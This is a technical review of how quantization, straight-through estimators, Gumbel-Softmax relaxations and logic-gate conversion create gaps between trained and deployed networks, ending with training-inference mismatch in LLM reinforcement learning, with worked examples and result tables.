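Dampening adds a penalty λ(w − ŵ)² to the loss, which pulls each latent weight w towards ŵ, the grid value it currently rounds to. In the example, this pull has strength λ at the threshold. With λ = 0.5, it is stronger than the push of 0.3 away from 1 but weaker than the push of 0.7 away from 0, so the weight ends up at 1 and stays there. With λ = 1, it is stronger than both, and a weight that starts at 0 stays at that wrong value.

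Nagel and colleagues saw the same trade-off in MobileNetV2. A constant λ of 0.001 raised accuracy from 69.50% to 69.96%, but 0.01 lowered it to 68.57%. Starting λ at zero and raising it to 0.001 during training gave the best result, 70.37%. Dampening made training about a third slower.

Freezing fixes only the weights whose flip frequency passes a limit, holding each one for the rest of training at the value it has rounded to most often (1 in the example). A strict limit from the start gave 69.18%, slightly worse than no freezing, because it fixed too many weights too early. Tightening the limit gradually gave 70.33%, left only 0.04% of weights flipping and added almost no training time. That makes freezing the more practical choice for small image networks. The gains can be larger when activations are quantized too. With weights and activations both at 3 bits, MobileNetV3-Small scored 52.0%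 with ordinary QAT, 58.9% with freezing and 59.0% with dampening.

### The case for letting weights flip

Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan argue in *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) that flipping is the main reason QAT works. They train with unrounded weights in the forward pass and add a dampening term with its sign reversed, which pushes each latent weight away from its grid value and towards the nearest threshold. They round the weights after training.

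On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 10.28% when rounded to 3 bits, no better than guessing. QAT scored 85.69% and the new method 84.94%, and the two were also within a point of each other at 4 bits. With only three possible values per weight, however, QAT scored 77.02% and the new method 44.59%, so QAT must be doing something else as well. The experiments also don't separate the effect of flipping from the effect of keeping weights near thresholds, where rounding errors are largest. Training with weights near thresholds might make a network robust to rounding even if no weight flipped back.

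The disagreement with Nagel and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because both groups accept that suppressing flips too early does harm, and Nagel and colleagues got their best results by suppressing them mainly towards the end of training. A reasonable reading is that crossing thresholds helps the network search for good grid values early in training and becomes mostly noise later.

Wenshøj and colleagues also found that a QAT model can lose most of its accuracy when run at higher precision than it was trained for. Their 3-bit ResNet-18 scored 85.69% with its rounded weights, but only 16.89% with the latent weights they came from and 17.42% when those latent weights were rounded to 4 bits. The drop isn't always this large; a small vision transformer scored 88.13% rounded and 86.94% unrounded. Still, latent weights are not a safe stand-in for the deployed model, and a model made by converting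 them to a format other than the one used in training needs to be tested again.

### Low-bit language models

Methods that work on image classifiers don't necessarily work on language models. Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 150 million weights from scratch on 107 billion tokens, using a 4-bit format for weights, activations and gradients. Dampening and freezing both made the final model considerably worse, even with tuned settings. In their view, these methods stop weights from improving during the long training that follows.

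They instead move each flipping latent weight to the grid value it currently rounds to, then let it train as usual. The reset does no immediate damage because the rounded weights don't change. In the example, a weight reset from 0.506 to 1.000 needs 167 updates to fall back to the threshold, and may never reach it if the learning rate is shrinking. A weight reset to 0 returns to the threshold sooner, in 72 updates, because the push in that direction is stronger. Together with a technique that keeps the largest activations at higher precision, resetting lowered the perplexity of a 370-million-weight model from 25.50 to 25.11, compared with 23.70 for 16-bit training.

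The largest test so far is by Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker AMD, who trained GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-weight design from OpenAI, from scratch in a 4-bit format. Every 200 updates, they checked for flipping weights and reset them. The resets lowered validation loss from 3.3418 to 3.3350, about halfway to the 3.3283 of 16-bit training. To reach a loss of 3.34, the 4-bit run needed 20% more updates than the 16-bit run without resets and 5% more with them. These percentages are coarse because the loss was measured only every 768 updates, and the run covered only about two billion tokens. Wang and colleagues also simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on other hardware, so they could not measure the speed of 4-bit training.

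Resetting still needs a detector and a limit. *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution* (Yang and Aamodt, September 2026) proposes a method with no settings to tune. After every update, the method ranks all the weights in a matrix and replaces each with the value that a bell curve centred on zero would have at that rank. It then rescales the matrix to a fixed size. For example, four weights crowded around a threshold at 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52 would become −1.15, −0.32, 0.32 and 1.15 before rescaling. This preserves the weights' order but spreads them out, and it keeps the share of weights near a threshold constant throughout training.

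Yang and Aamodt tested this on language models with 1-bit or 2-bit weights and activations. In the largest model, which had 610 million 1-bit weights, perplexity fell from 25.89 to 24.49. Across their experiments, perplexity fell by an average of 2.5 points and training took about 4% longer, although in one small 1-bit model perplexity rose from 51.23 to 52.79. On a synthetic problem, the new method's error was 0.045, compared with 0.030 for well-tuned dampening and 0.375 for badly tuned dampening, so its main advantage is that it avoids the search for the right setting. The method suits long training from scratch. When training was short and data scarce, flipping was less severe and the gains were small and inconsistent, so Yang and Aamodt warn that it may not suit fine-tuning.

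*StableQAT*, from January 2026, changes the backward function instead. It rotates the staircase of the rounding function by 45 degrees to get a regular zigzag, approximates the zigzag with a single sine wave, and rotates the result back. The resulting slope is small in the middle of each rounding interval (about 0.03 at the default setting) and rises to 1 at the thresholds. It is always positive and equals the plain STE's slope at the thresholds, where weights flip, so by Nagel and colleagues' argument StableQAT can't stop the flips.

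The paper's headline gains, of up to 6.88 points, are in comparison with an older smooth estimator called DSQ. The comparison with ParetoQ, a strong QAT method that uses the plain STE, is more informative. These are average scores on eight benchmarks for two Llama models, in percent:

| Model | Bits | Learning rate | ParetoQ | StableQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 4 | 0.00001 | 57.24 | 57.87 |
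| 1 billion weights | 4 | 0.0001 | 60.96 | 61.24 |
| 1 billion weights | 3 | 0.00001 | 38.92 | 45.18 |
| 1 billion weights | 3 | 0.0002 | 59.57 | 60.12 |
| 1 billion weights | 2 | 0.0001 | 57.29 | 58.08 |
| 3 billion weights | 4 | 0.0001 | 66.81 | 67.15 |
| 3 billion weights | 3 | 0.0001 | 66.50 | 66.90 |
| 3 billion weights | 2 | 0.0001 | 61.69 | 63.05 |

StableQAT is ahead in every row, with almost no extra computation. But its one large lead, at 3 bits with a very low learning rate, shrinks to about half a point with a higher learning rate and twice as much training text. Schoenbauer and colleagues' theory roughly predicts this, since it treats a new backward function for weights as equivalent to a change of learning rate. The more convincing benefit is that StableQAT's results varied less across learning rates and random seeds. In the last row, DSQ scored higher than both, at 63.78%.

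There is less evidence for Q-MINO, which Li published in October 2026. The optimizer looks for the shortest weighted average of recent gradients, with a penalty for gradients it measured at rounded weights different from the current ones. The average must also agree to a minimum degree with the latest smoothed gradient. In the one-weight example, the gradients of +0.3 and −0.7 largely cancel, so the latent weight would move less.

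Li tested Q-MINO on mathematical test functions and a small image classifier for CIFAR-10, not on language models. At 2 bits, the classifier reached 74.55% accuracy with Q-MINO, compared with 68.76% for ordinary gradient descent with the STE and 76.09% for Adam with the STE. At 4 and 8 bits, Q-MINO trailed both by more than three points. It loses only about two points between 8 bits and 2, which Li emphasises, but mainly because its 8-bit score is low. Storing four past gradients and four sets of rounded weights would also take a lot of memory for a large model. These results give little reason to choose Q-MINO over Adam.

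### Codebooks that lose touch with the network

Vector-quantized networks have a related instability. They replace a whole vector of activations (an embedding) with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, instead of rounding single numbers to a fixed grid. Many image and speech generators work this way. The STE copies the gradient at the chosen entry back to the embedding, and an additional loss pulls the entry and the embedding together.

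In a learned codebook, the entries have to move with the embeddings, but only entries that are nearest to some embedding receive updates. Suppose a codebook has entries at 0 and 1, and the network produces embeddings near 0.2 and 0.9. If training shifts the embeddings to 3.2 and 3.9, both are now nearest to the entry at 1. That entry moves towards them, while the other gets no gradient and stays at 0. Both embeddings are then quantized to the same value, so the distinction between them is lost, and the entry at 0 is unlikely to be nearest to any embedding again.

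*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) describes a ResNet18 classifier whose codebook entries were placed to match the embeddings at the start. Within a few updates, more than 95% of the entries were out of use. The mismatch between entries and embeddings also makes the gradients worse, because the straight-through estimator applies a gradient measured at the codebook entry to an embedding that may be far away. If the rest of the network is smooth, the resulting error is at most proportional to that distance.

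Their main remedy gives all entries a shared mean and scale, which training updates along with the individual entries. In the example, raising the shared mean by 3 moves the entries to 3 and 4, and each embedding has its own entry again. They also tried updating the codebook before the rest of the network at each step, so that the entries are closer to the embeddings when the STE is applied. An older remedy replaces any entry that has gone unused for 20 updates with a randomly chosen embedding. These are the accuracies on a 100-class version of ImageNet, in percent:

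| Network | No remedy | Shared mean and scale | Codebook first | Replacing unused entries | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.2 | 55.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| ResNet18 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Small vision transformer | 48.6 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 54.4 | 56.7 |

The last column also includes a small correction for the codebook's delay in following the embeddings. No single remedy is best for all three networks, but combining them always helps.

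Monitoring how many entries are in use is safer than relying only on the distance between embeddings and entries. Huh and colleagues warn that after a collapse, the network learns to produce embeddings that match the few surviving entries almost perfectly, so the measured error falls towards zero. In AlexNet, the effective number of entries was about 11 without any remedy and 648 with the shared mean and scale.

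## Relaxing a discrete choice and converting it back

Copying a gradient from a codebook entry to the embedding it replaces is roughly justified when the two are close. Many discrete choices have no such distance between options. There is no gate between AND and OR, and a model that describes an image with one of eight symbols can't use a value between two symbols. In these cases, training usually gives each option a probability and adjusts the probabilities. This relaxation can fail because training finds a mixture of options that no discrete model can match, or because conversion picks the wrong option from a good mixture.

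### The Gumbel-Softmax construction

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) introduced the standard relaxation for random choices in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. Maddison and colleagues independently published the same construction that year and called it the Concrete distribution.

It starts from an exact way of picking an option at random. Take the logarithm of each option's probability, add a separate random number g to each, and choose the option with the highest total. If g = −log(−log u), where u is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then each option wins with exactly its own probability. (Statisticians call the distribution of g the Gumbel distribution.) Once the noise is fixed, the totals change smoothly with the probabilities, and only the final argmax jumps. Gumbel-Softmax replaces that argmax with a softmax at temperature τ:

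y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

Here π_i is the probability of option i and y_i is its share of the mixture. This is one draw for three options:

| Option | Probability | Noise | Total | Share at τ = 10 | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0.348 | 0.411 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.10 | −0.10 | 0.355 | 0.505 | 0.888 |
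| 3 | 0.1 | 0.40 | −1.90 | 0.297 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

Exact sampling would pick option 2 here. The mixture is close to that choice at a temperature of 0.1 and close to an even blend of the options at 10.

A low temperature therefore makes the relaxed model more like the discrete one, which reduces the bias of the gradient. But it also raises the variance, meaning that the gradient differs more from draw to draw. With only two options, one option's share is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two totals. At τ = 1, its slope is 0.25 when the totals are tied and 0.20 when they differ by 1. At τ = 0.1, the slope is 2.5 at a tie and 0.0005 at a difference of 1. Most draws then barely change the probabilities, while a few change them a lot.

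Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2022) state in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* that the Gumbel-Softmax gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the relaxed model's loss, but a biased estimate of the gradient of the discrete model's loss. Jang and colleagues handle the trade-off by starting at a high temperature and lowering it during training. In their image generators, they stopped at 0.5, so the mixture never became fully discrete.

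### A coin that training gets wrong

*REBAR* (Tucker et al., 2017) uses a one-parameter problem to show how much harm bias can do. A coin b comes up 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the goal is to choose p to minimise the expected value of (b − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when b is 1 and 0.2025 when b is 0, so the expected loss is 0.2025 + 0.10p. The true gradient with respect to p is therefore +0.10 for every p, and the best p is 0.

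The simplest straight-through estimator (STE) uses the coin's actual value in the forward pass and treats it as p in the backward pass. The slope of the loss is 2(b − 0.45), which is 1.10 when b is 1 and −0.90 when b is 0. The average slope is therefore 1.10p − 0.90(1 − p) = 2(p − 0.45). This is negative when p is below 0.45 and positive when p is above it, so training moves p to 0.45 from either side. The expected loss there is 0.2475, compared with 0.2025 at the true optimum.

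A relaxation can go wrong by reaching a low loss at values the discrete model can't take. A relaxed b can take any value between 0 and 1, and its loss is zero at 0.45, but a discrete b can only be 0 or 1. In Tucker and colleagues' experiment, the relaxed estimator converged to a random choice between 0 and 1, while all the unbiased estimators found the right answer. Lowering the temperature was enough to get an acceptable solution in this simple case.

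The effect of the error depends on how the deployed model makes the choice. If it always picks the more likely option, a p of 0.45 becomes 0, which happens to correct the error. If it still samples the choice using p, as many generative models do, the loss stays at 0.2475.

### What unbiased gradients cost

One could compute the exact gradient by trying every combination of choices, but a layer of 200 binary units has 2^200 of them. The classic unbiased estimator, REINFORCE (also called the score-function estimator), samples one combination, measures the loss and multiplies it by the slope of the log-probability of that outcome. For the coin, this gives 0.3025/p when b is 1 and −0.2025/(1 − p) when b is 0. At p = 0.5, the two values are 0.605 and −0.405. Their average is 0.10, the exact gradient, but each differs from it by about 0.5.

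Subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the average estimate unchanged and can remove most of the noise. If the constant is 0.25, the two estimates for the coin become 0.105 and 0.095. In a network with hundreds of random units, no constant works this well, because the loss also depends on the values of the other units. REBAR instead subtracts a quantity based on the relaxed model and adds a correction that keeps the average right. That quantity tends to rise and fall with the discrete model's loss. Since the result is unbiased at every temperature, training can adjust the temperature purely to reduce noise.

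REBAR's gradients had the lowest variance of the unbiased methods that Tucker and colleagues compared on generative models of handwritten characters. But each update takes twice as much computation as a plain relaxation, and the basic version for networks with several random layers needs one forward pass per layer. In *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, Shekhovtsov (2021) calls unbiased estimators impractical in deep networks, but also reports "serious issues" with some of the biased methods meant to improve on the STE.

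Jang and colleagues compared biased and unbiased methods on two tasks with MNIST digits: completing the lower half of a digit from the upper half, and generating whole digits. Some networks used binary units and others used units with ten options. The numbers are losses on test images, so lower is better:

| Method | Completing, binary | Completing, ten options | Generating, binary | Generating, ten options |
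|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE (unbiased) | 72.0 | 73.1 | 112.2 | 110.6 |
| MuProp (unbiased, less noisy) | 58.9 | 63.0 | 109.7 | 107.0 |
| Plain STE | 58.9 | 61.8 | 116.0 | 110.9 |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 58.5 | 59.0 | 105.0 | 101.5 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 59.3 | 59.7 | 111.5 | 107.8 |

The last method picks a single option in the forward pass and uses the Gumbel-Softmax mixture only for the gradient. The fully relaxed version beat it in all four columns, even though Jang and colleagues converted every model to discrete choices before testing it. On these tasks, the relaxation's smoother gradients helped more than an exact match between training and deployment. The comparison predates REBAR, and the networks were small.

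### Separate temperatures for the two passes

A straight-through method needs a forward pass random enough to try different options and a backward pass that spreads the gradient widely enough to train rarely chosen ones. A single temperature can't control both well. The usual methods tie the randomness and the gradient spread together or fix one of them. In straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, for example, the temperature affects only the gradient, and the forward pass always samples from the current probabilities.

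Shah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator*, simply use two temperatures. The best settings differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Forward temperature | Backward temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying clothing images with binary units | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Compressing digits into four symbols, each from a list of eight | 2.0 | 0.5 |
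| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs with a logic gate network | 0.1 | 2.0 |

On the clothing images, 11% of the binary units received almost no gradient at the end of training, compared with 47% with one shared temperature and 60% with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. The compression task needed more randomness, because compression models often end up using only a few of the available symbols. With a forward temperature of 2.0, the model used the equivalent of 7.9 of the 8 symbols and converged from every random seed, while none of the older methods converged reliably.

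Having two temperatures also gives the search more settings to try, so tuning may account for some of the advantage. But tuning seems unlikely to explain such large differences in dead units and unused symbols. Shah and colleagues recommend tuning the forward temperature first and the backward one second, which takes much less compute than trying every pair.

### From a mixture of gates to a single gate

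Differentiable logic gate networks are well suited to studying conversion because every unit must choose one discrete gate, and the deployed network consists only of those gates. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) describes how each unit learns a mixture of the 16 possible gates. Before training, the software randomly selects the unit's two inputs from the previous layer, and they stay fixed. A softmax over one adjustable score per gate gives the mixture's weights. Each gate also needs a version that accepts fractions, so AND, for example, becomes a·b, and OR becomes a + b − a·b. The units in the last layer form one group per class, and the network predicts the class whose group has the highest total.

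Searching the discrete networks directly is infeasible because a network with six layers of 64,000 units has 16^384,000 possible assignments of gates. The relaxed network is smooth everywhere, so ordinary gradient descent can train it.

When argmax then converts the network, the gate with the largest weight isn't always the one that behaves most like the mixture. Suppose a unit has weight 0.4 on the gate "A", which passes on its first input, 0.3 on "B", which passes on its second, and 0.3 on OR:

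| First input | Second input | A | B | OR | Mixture | After argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture's outputs are closer to OR's than to any other gate's, and rounding them gives OR exactly. But argmax picks A, which has the largest single weight because B and OR split the rest.

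### How large the gap is, and how to close it

Yousefi and colleagues measured the gap as the difference in accuracy between the relaxed network and its converted form. In networks with six layers of 64,000 units each, conversion lowered test accuracy from 52.04% to 50.72% on CIFAR-10, and from 98.33% to 98.16% on MNIST. In CIFAR-10 networks with 256,000 units per layer, the gap grew as the number of layers rose from 6 to 12, and it took longer to shrink during training.

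In the 12-layer network, 49.81% of the units, most of them in the early layers, still spread their weight over the gates about as widely as they had before training. Yousefi and colleagues call these units unused gates, but "undecided" would be a better word because argmax still turns each one into a working gate.

Their remedy is straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. In each forward pass, they add Gumbel noise to every unit's scores and run only the gate with the highest total, but they compute gradients from the mixture. This reduced the gap by 98% and left no undecided units. The network also reached the standard network's best accuracy 4.5 times sooner. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.0 mostly slowed training. The iterations needed to come within a point of the run's best accuracy rose from 440,000 to 918,000, while final accuracy rose from 56.8% to 57.5%. At a temperature of 2.0, accuracy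 was only 48.0%.

Yousefi and colleagues show that averaging the loss of a relaxed unit over Gumbel noise adds a penalty of roughly π²/(12τ²) times the total curvature of the loss, where π is the usual constant. This penalty steers training towards flat regions, where a small change such as conversion raises the loss only slightly.

*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) disputes this explanation, partly because the derivation assumes that the forward pass uses a mixture, whereas the method runs a single gate. The formula also leaves out terms that grow as 1/τ³, so it is least reliable at the low temperatures where it predicts the strongest effect.

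Kim first splits the gap in two to separate the possible causes. The selection gap is the accuracy lost when argmax replaces the mixture with one gate. The computation gap is the accuracy lost when that gate then works on zeros and ones instead of fractions. For example, a relaxed AND with inputs of 0.6 and 0.7 outputs 0.42, but if the deployed circuit reads both inputs as 1, it outputs 1. The computation gap is the same for all training methods and disappears if the network's inputs are already binary. On MNIST with grey pixels, it was about 0.2 points.

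Kim then trained networks with and without noise, using either a mixture or a single gate in the forward pass. These are the selection gaps for six-layer networks on black-and-white MNIST digits at a temperature of 2.0, in percentage points:

| Forward pass | Noise | Gap after training | Largest gap during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | No | 0.6 | 24 |
| Mixture | Yes | 2.1 | 40 |
| Single gate | No | 0 | 0 |
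| Single gate | Yes | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Noise made the gap larger with a mixture, but with a single gate the gap was zero or nearly zero, with or without noise. If training always runs the gate that argmax would pick, there is no selection gap by construction, so this part of Kim's argument is hard to dispute. The effect of noise is less settled, because in Yousefi and colleagues' 12-layer network, adding noise to a mixture seems to have reduced the gap somewhat. Running a single gate reduced it further.

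The large gaps in the table are temporary. Stopping training early could lose 24 or 40 points on conversion, but by the end most units had settled on a gate. At a temperature of 1.0, the mixture without noise never had a gap above 0.1 points.

Other recent work also runs single gates during training and extends the idea to the wiring. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) uses argmax to choose both the gate and its inputs. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) does the same, and gives the short formula that makes it work in code:

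output = soft + stopgrad(hard − soft)

"Stopgrad" makes the software treat the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. If the mixture gives 0.7 and the chosen gate gives 1, the output is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, but the gradient is that of the mixture.

### No gap does not mean a better network

Removing the gap barely improved the best accuracy in Kim's experiments. On a binary version of CIFAR-10, every method had a deployed accuracy between 58.0% and 58.6% at its best temperature. But at their worst temperatures, the mixture without noise fell to 50.7%, the single gate without noise to 50.9%, and the single gate with noise, which is Yousefi and colleagues' method, to 18.9%.

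Kim attributes the collapse to early bad choices that reinforce themselves, because at a low temperature nearly all the gradient goes to whichever gate the noise selected. But Yousefi and colleagues reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 0.05, one of the settings at which Kim's networks failed. Their network needed about 600,000 iterations to get close to its best accuracy, and Kim stopped at 60,000 (with larger batches), so part of the collapse may be slow training.

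Kim's remedy, CAGE, sets the backward temperature automatically. Its main benefit is that nobody has to search for a good value. The temperature starts near 3.0, which spreads the gradient over all the gates, and falls towards 0.5 as the units put more of their weight on a single gate. When that weight averages 90%, the temperature is about 0.77. Changing the temperature is safe because it doesn't affect which gate the forward pass runs. With CAGE, the worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 57.6% without noise and 58.0% with it.

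### Why confident gates are no guarantee

Gerlach proves that argmax can fail even when every unit is confident, because many small errors can add up.

Suppose a network must predict an outcome that equals 1 in 64% of cases and 0 otherwise, from an input that carries no useful information. Under squared loss, the best prediction is 0.64. The network has 1,000 units, and its output is 0.064 times their sum. Each unit puts 99% of its weight on the gate that always outputs 0 and 1% on the gate that always outputs 1. In the relaxed network, every unit outputs 0.01, the units sum to 10, and the prediction is 0.64, which is optimal.

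Argmax sets every unit to 0, so the deployed network predicts 0 and has a loss of 0.64², or about 0.41. A perfect discrete network exists, since setting any 10 units to 1 would give 0.64. Choosing each gate at random according to its weights would give an average loss of only about 0.04. Adding units can bring the confidence arbitrarily close to 100% without changing the loss from argmax.

The example is artificial because its units ignore their inputs. But real logic gate networks also add up the outputs of thousands of units to score each class, so small errors in the same direction could accumulate there too.

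Gerlach also describes a conversion that limits this problem. It fixes the gates one at a time, choosing for each one the option with the lowest expected loss when the remaining gates are drawn at random according to their weights. The resulting network's loss is never higher than the average loss of networks drawn entirely at random from those weights. But computing the expected losses exactly requires averaging over exponentially many networks, so the method can only be approximated in practice.

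### The same problem in architecture search

Researchers had already encountered this problem in differentiable architecture search, which uses gradients to design a neural network. The best-known method, DARTS (Liu and colleagues, 2019), trains a large network in which each connection computes a weighted blend of candidate operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection that copies its input. After training, it keeps the operations with the largest weights.

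As Gerlach recounts, Wang, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (2021) that these weights need not reflect how much an operation contributes to the task. For example, an operation with weight 0.6 whose output is always near zero contributes less than one with weight 0.4 and a large output. DARTS also tends to fill networks with skip connections, which have no trainable parameters. Wang, Cheng and colleagues proposed perturbing the trained network and choosing operations by how this affects its performance.

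Yousefi and colleagues point out that users of architecture search can often retrain the chosen network, so that the remaining operations adapt to each other. Logic gate networks lack this advantage because a gate has no weights of its own to retrain. A bad choice of gate therefore stays in the deployed network unless training continues after the choice.

### Measuring the effect of a gate and freezing it early

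Gerlach estimates how much each gate would change the loss, because running the network to test every gate in every unit would take far too long. The estimate multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to a unit's output, which the training software already computes, by the change in output that the gate would cause. If the slope is −0.5 and switching from the mixture to OR would raise the output by 0.3, the predicted change in loss is −0.15.

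Picking the gate with the best predicted effect failed. In some layers, the gates that looked best tended to do the most harm. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which holds only for small changes, and picking the best score favours large ones. The median squared change in a unit's output was 0.42 for gates chosen this way, compared with 0.0000029 for argmax gates. Gerlach tried restricting the choice to gates that caused small changes, but the apparent advantage over argmax disappeared on data not used for the selection.

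The estimate did work for judging the argmax gate. In the last convolutional layer of one network, the predicted and measured effects of fixing that gate had a rank correlation of 0.99. The unit's entropy, which measures how evenly its probability is spread across the possible gates, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effect. In the other layers and in a second network, the estimate's correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.87 and were always higher than those for entropy. Entropy is therefore a poor guide to whether converting a unit will cause harm.

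Gerlach used this to freeze gates progressively. After a period of ordinary relaxed training, the method fixes a unit to its argmax gate once the smoothed estimate has predicted a lower loss at three checks in a row. The remaining units continue training and can adapt to the fixed ones. The experiments compared this with several simpler schedules on two types of convolutional logic gate network, Compact and TreeLogicNet. These are the accuracies of the deployed networks on CIFAR-10, in percent:

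| Method | Compact, small | Compact, medium | TreeLogicNet, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze by predicted effect on the loss | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 |
| Freeze when a unit's entropy settles | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 |
| Freeze layer by layer | 64.10 | 67.67 | 60.63 |
| Freeze everything at once | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 |
| Argmax after training | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 |
| CAGE | 63.32 | 68.23 | 59.98 |

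Freezing gates by predicted effect beat ordinary conversion by about 1.5 points in every column, but freezing all the gates at once, partway through training, did as well and needs no estimate. Gerlach concludes that exposing the network to discrete computation during training matters more than the order in which gates freeze. The schedules are also sensitive to other settings. Compact networks keep trying new connections during training, and when the small one stopped trying them at the start of freezing, the layer-by-layer method rose from 64.10% to 65.99%.

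CAGE has no selection gap, yet on the small Compact network it finished 1.3 points below ordinary relaxed training followed by argmax.

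## Reinforcement learning when text is generated and gradients are computed by different software

In the cases so far, somebody deliberately changed the model by rounding its weights or picking one gate from a mixture. In reinforcement learning, the trained and deployed models can differ even though they have the same weights.

Reinforcement learning gives a language model problems to solve, scores its answers, and makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which generating the answers took about 80% of the training time. Developers therefore use separate, faster software for that step. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and a training engine such as FSDP computes the gradients. Both load the same weights but assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

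The differences come from rounding. A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With two significant digits, adding 1.0 + 0.04 + 0.04 from left to right gives 1.0, because 1.04 rounds to 1.0 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.08, which rounds to 1.1. The two engines use different kernels (the routines that run on a graphics card), which add numbers in different orders. The order can also depend on how many requests the engine handles at once and, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains, on how many graphics cards share each calculation. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a single saved model as behaving like several slightly different ones, depending on where it runs.

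*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. After the words "The problem states", the inference engine generated "that". With the same weights and the same text, the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon followed by a line break.

If users are served by the same kind of inference engine that generates text during training, that engine runs the deployed model and the training engine runs a surrogate. The weights that score best in the training engine may not score best in the inference engine, a problem that Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a deployment gap in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*.

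### Where the mismatch enters the gradient

Let p be the probability that the training engine gives a token and q the probability that the inference engine gives it, with the same weights. The mismatch ratio is k = p/q. Training needs the average of A·∇log p over tokens drawn from p, where the advantage A is how much better the answer scored than other answers to the same problem. But the tokens were drawn from q. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by k:

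gradient = average over tokens drawn from q of k · A · ∇log p

For example, if p is 0.3 and q is 0.2, the token turns up about 20 times in 100 draws. Counting each occurrence 1.5 times gives about 30, the number expected if the training engine had made the 100 draws.

GRPO, a widely used training method, already contains another ratio. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective for each token as:

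k · min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)

ρ measures how much the training engine's probability for the token has changed since the model wrote the answer. Clipping ρ to a range around 1 stops one batch from changing the model too much. Clipping does not affect k, and leaving k out amounts to assuming that both engines give the token the same probability.

Small differences in token probabilities add up over a long answer, because the ratio for the whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token's log-probability is off by about 0.01 and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and their sum over 10,000 tokens is typically about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The probability of the whole answer is then too high or too low by a factor of about e, or 2.7. If all the errors had the same sign, the sum would be about 100.

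Weighting each token separately ignores this build-up, because it doesn't correct the probability of the text before the token. It is a first-order approximation to weighting whole answers and works only while the ratios stay close to 1. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Precision* that the error in an uncorrected gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length.

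### Whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse

Reinforcement learning runs often improve for hundreds of updates and then collapse, with rewards falling quickly. Bad settings or a flawed reward can also cause this, so a collapse in a run with mismatched engines is weak evidence that the mismatch caused it. The best test uses VeXact, an inference engine built for the *Diagnosing* study to eliminate the mismatch. It uses the same model code as the training engine, and its kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the two engines' log-probabilities agree to the last bit.

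The first experiments used REINFORCE with one update per batch, so neither clipping nor out-of-date answers could affect the result. The larger model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. With vLLM, training went well until about step 280. The training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534. A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights and no experts was also much more stable with VeXact.

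Since only the inference engine changed, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse. All the tasks were mathematical, though, so it is less clear how often this happens in other domains.

The average disagreement in these experiments was small, but on a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1.0. Common ways of handling the old probability in GRPO didn't prevent the reward from falling. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, when the training engine recomputed the old probability, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, and eventually to almost zero. When the old probability came directly from the inference engine, the reward fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93.

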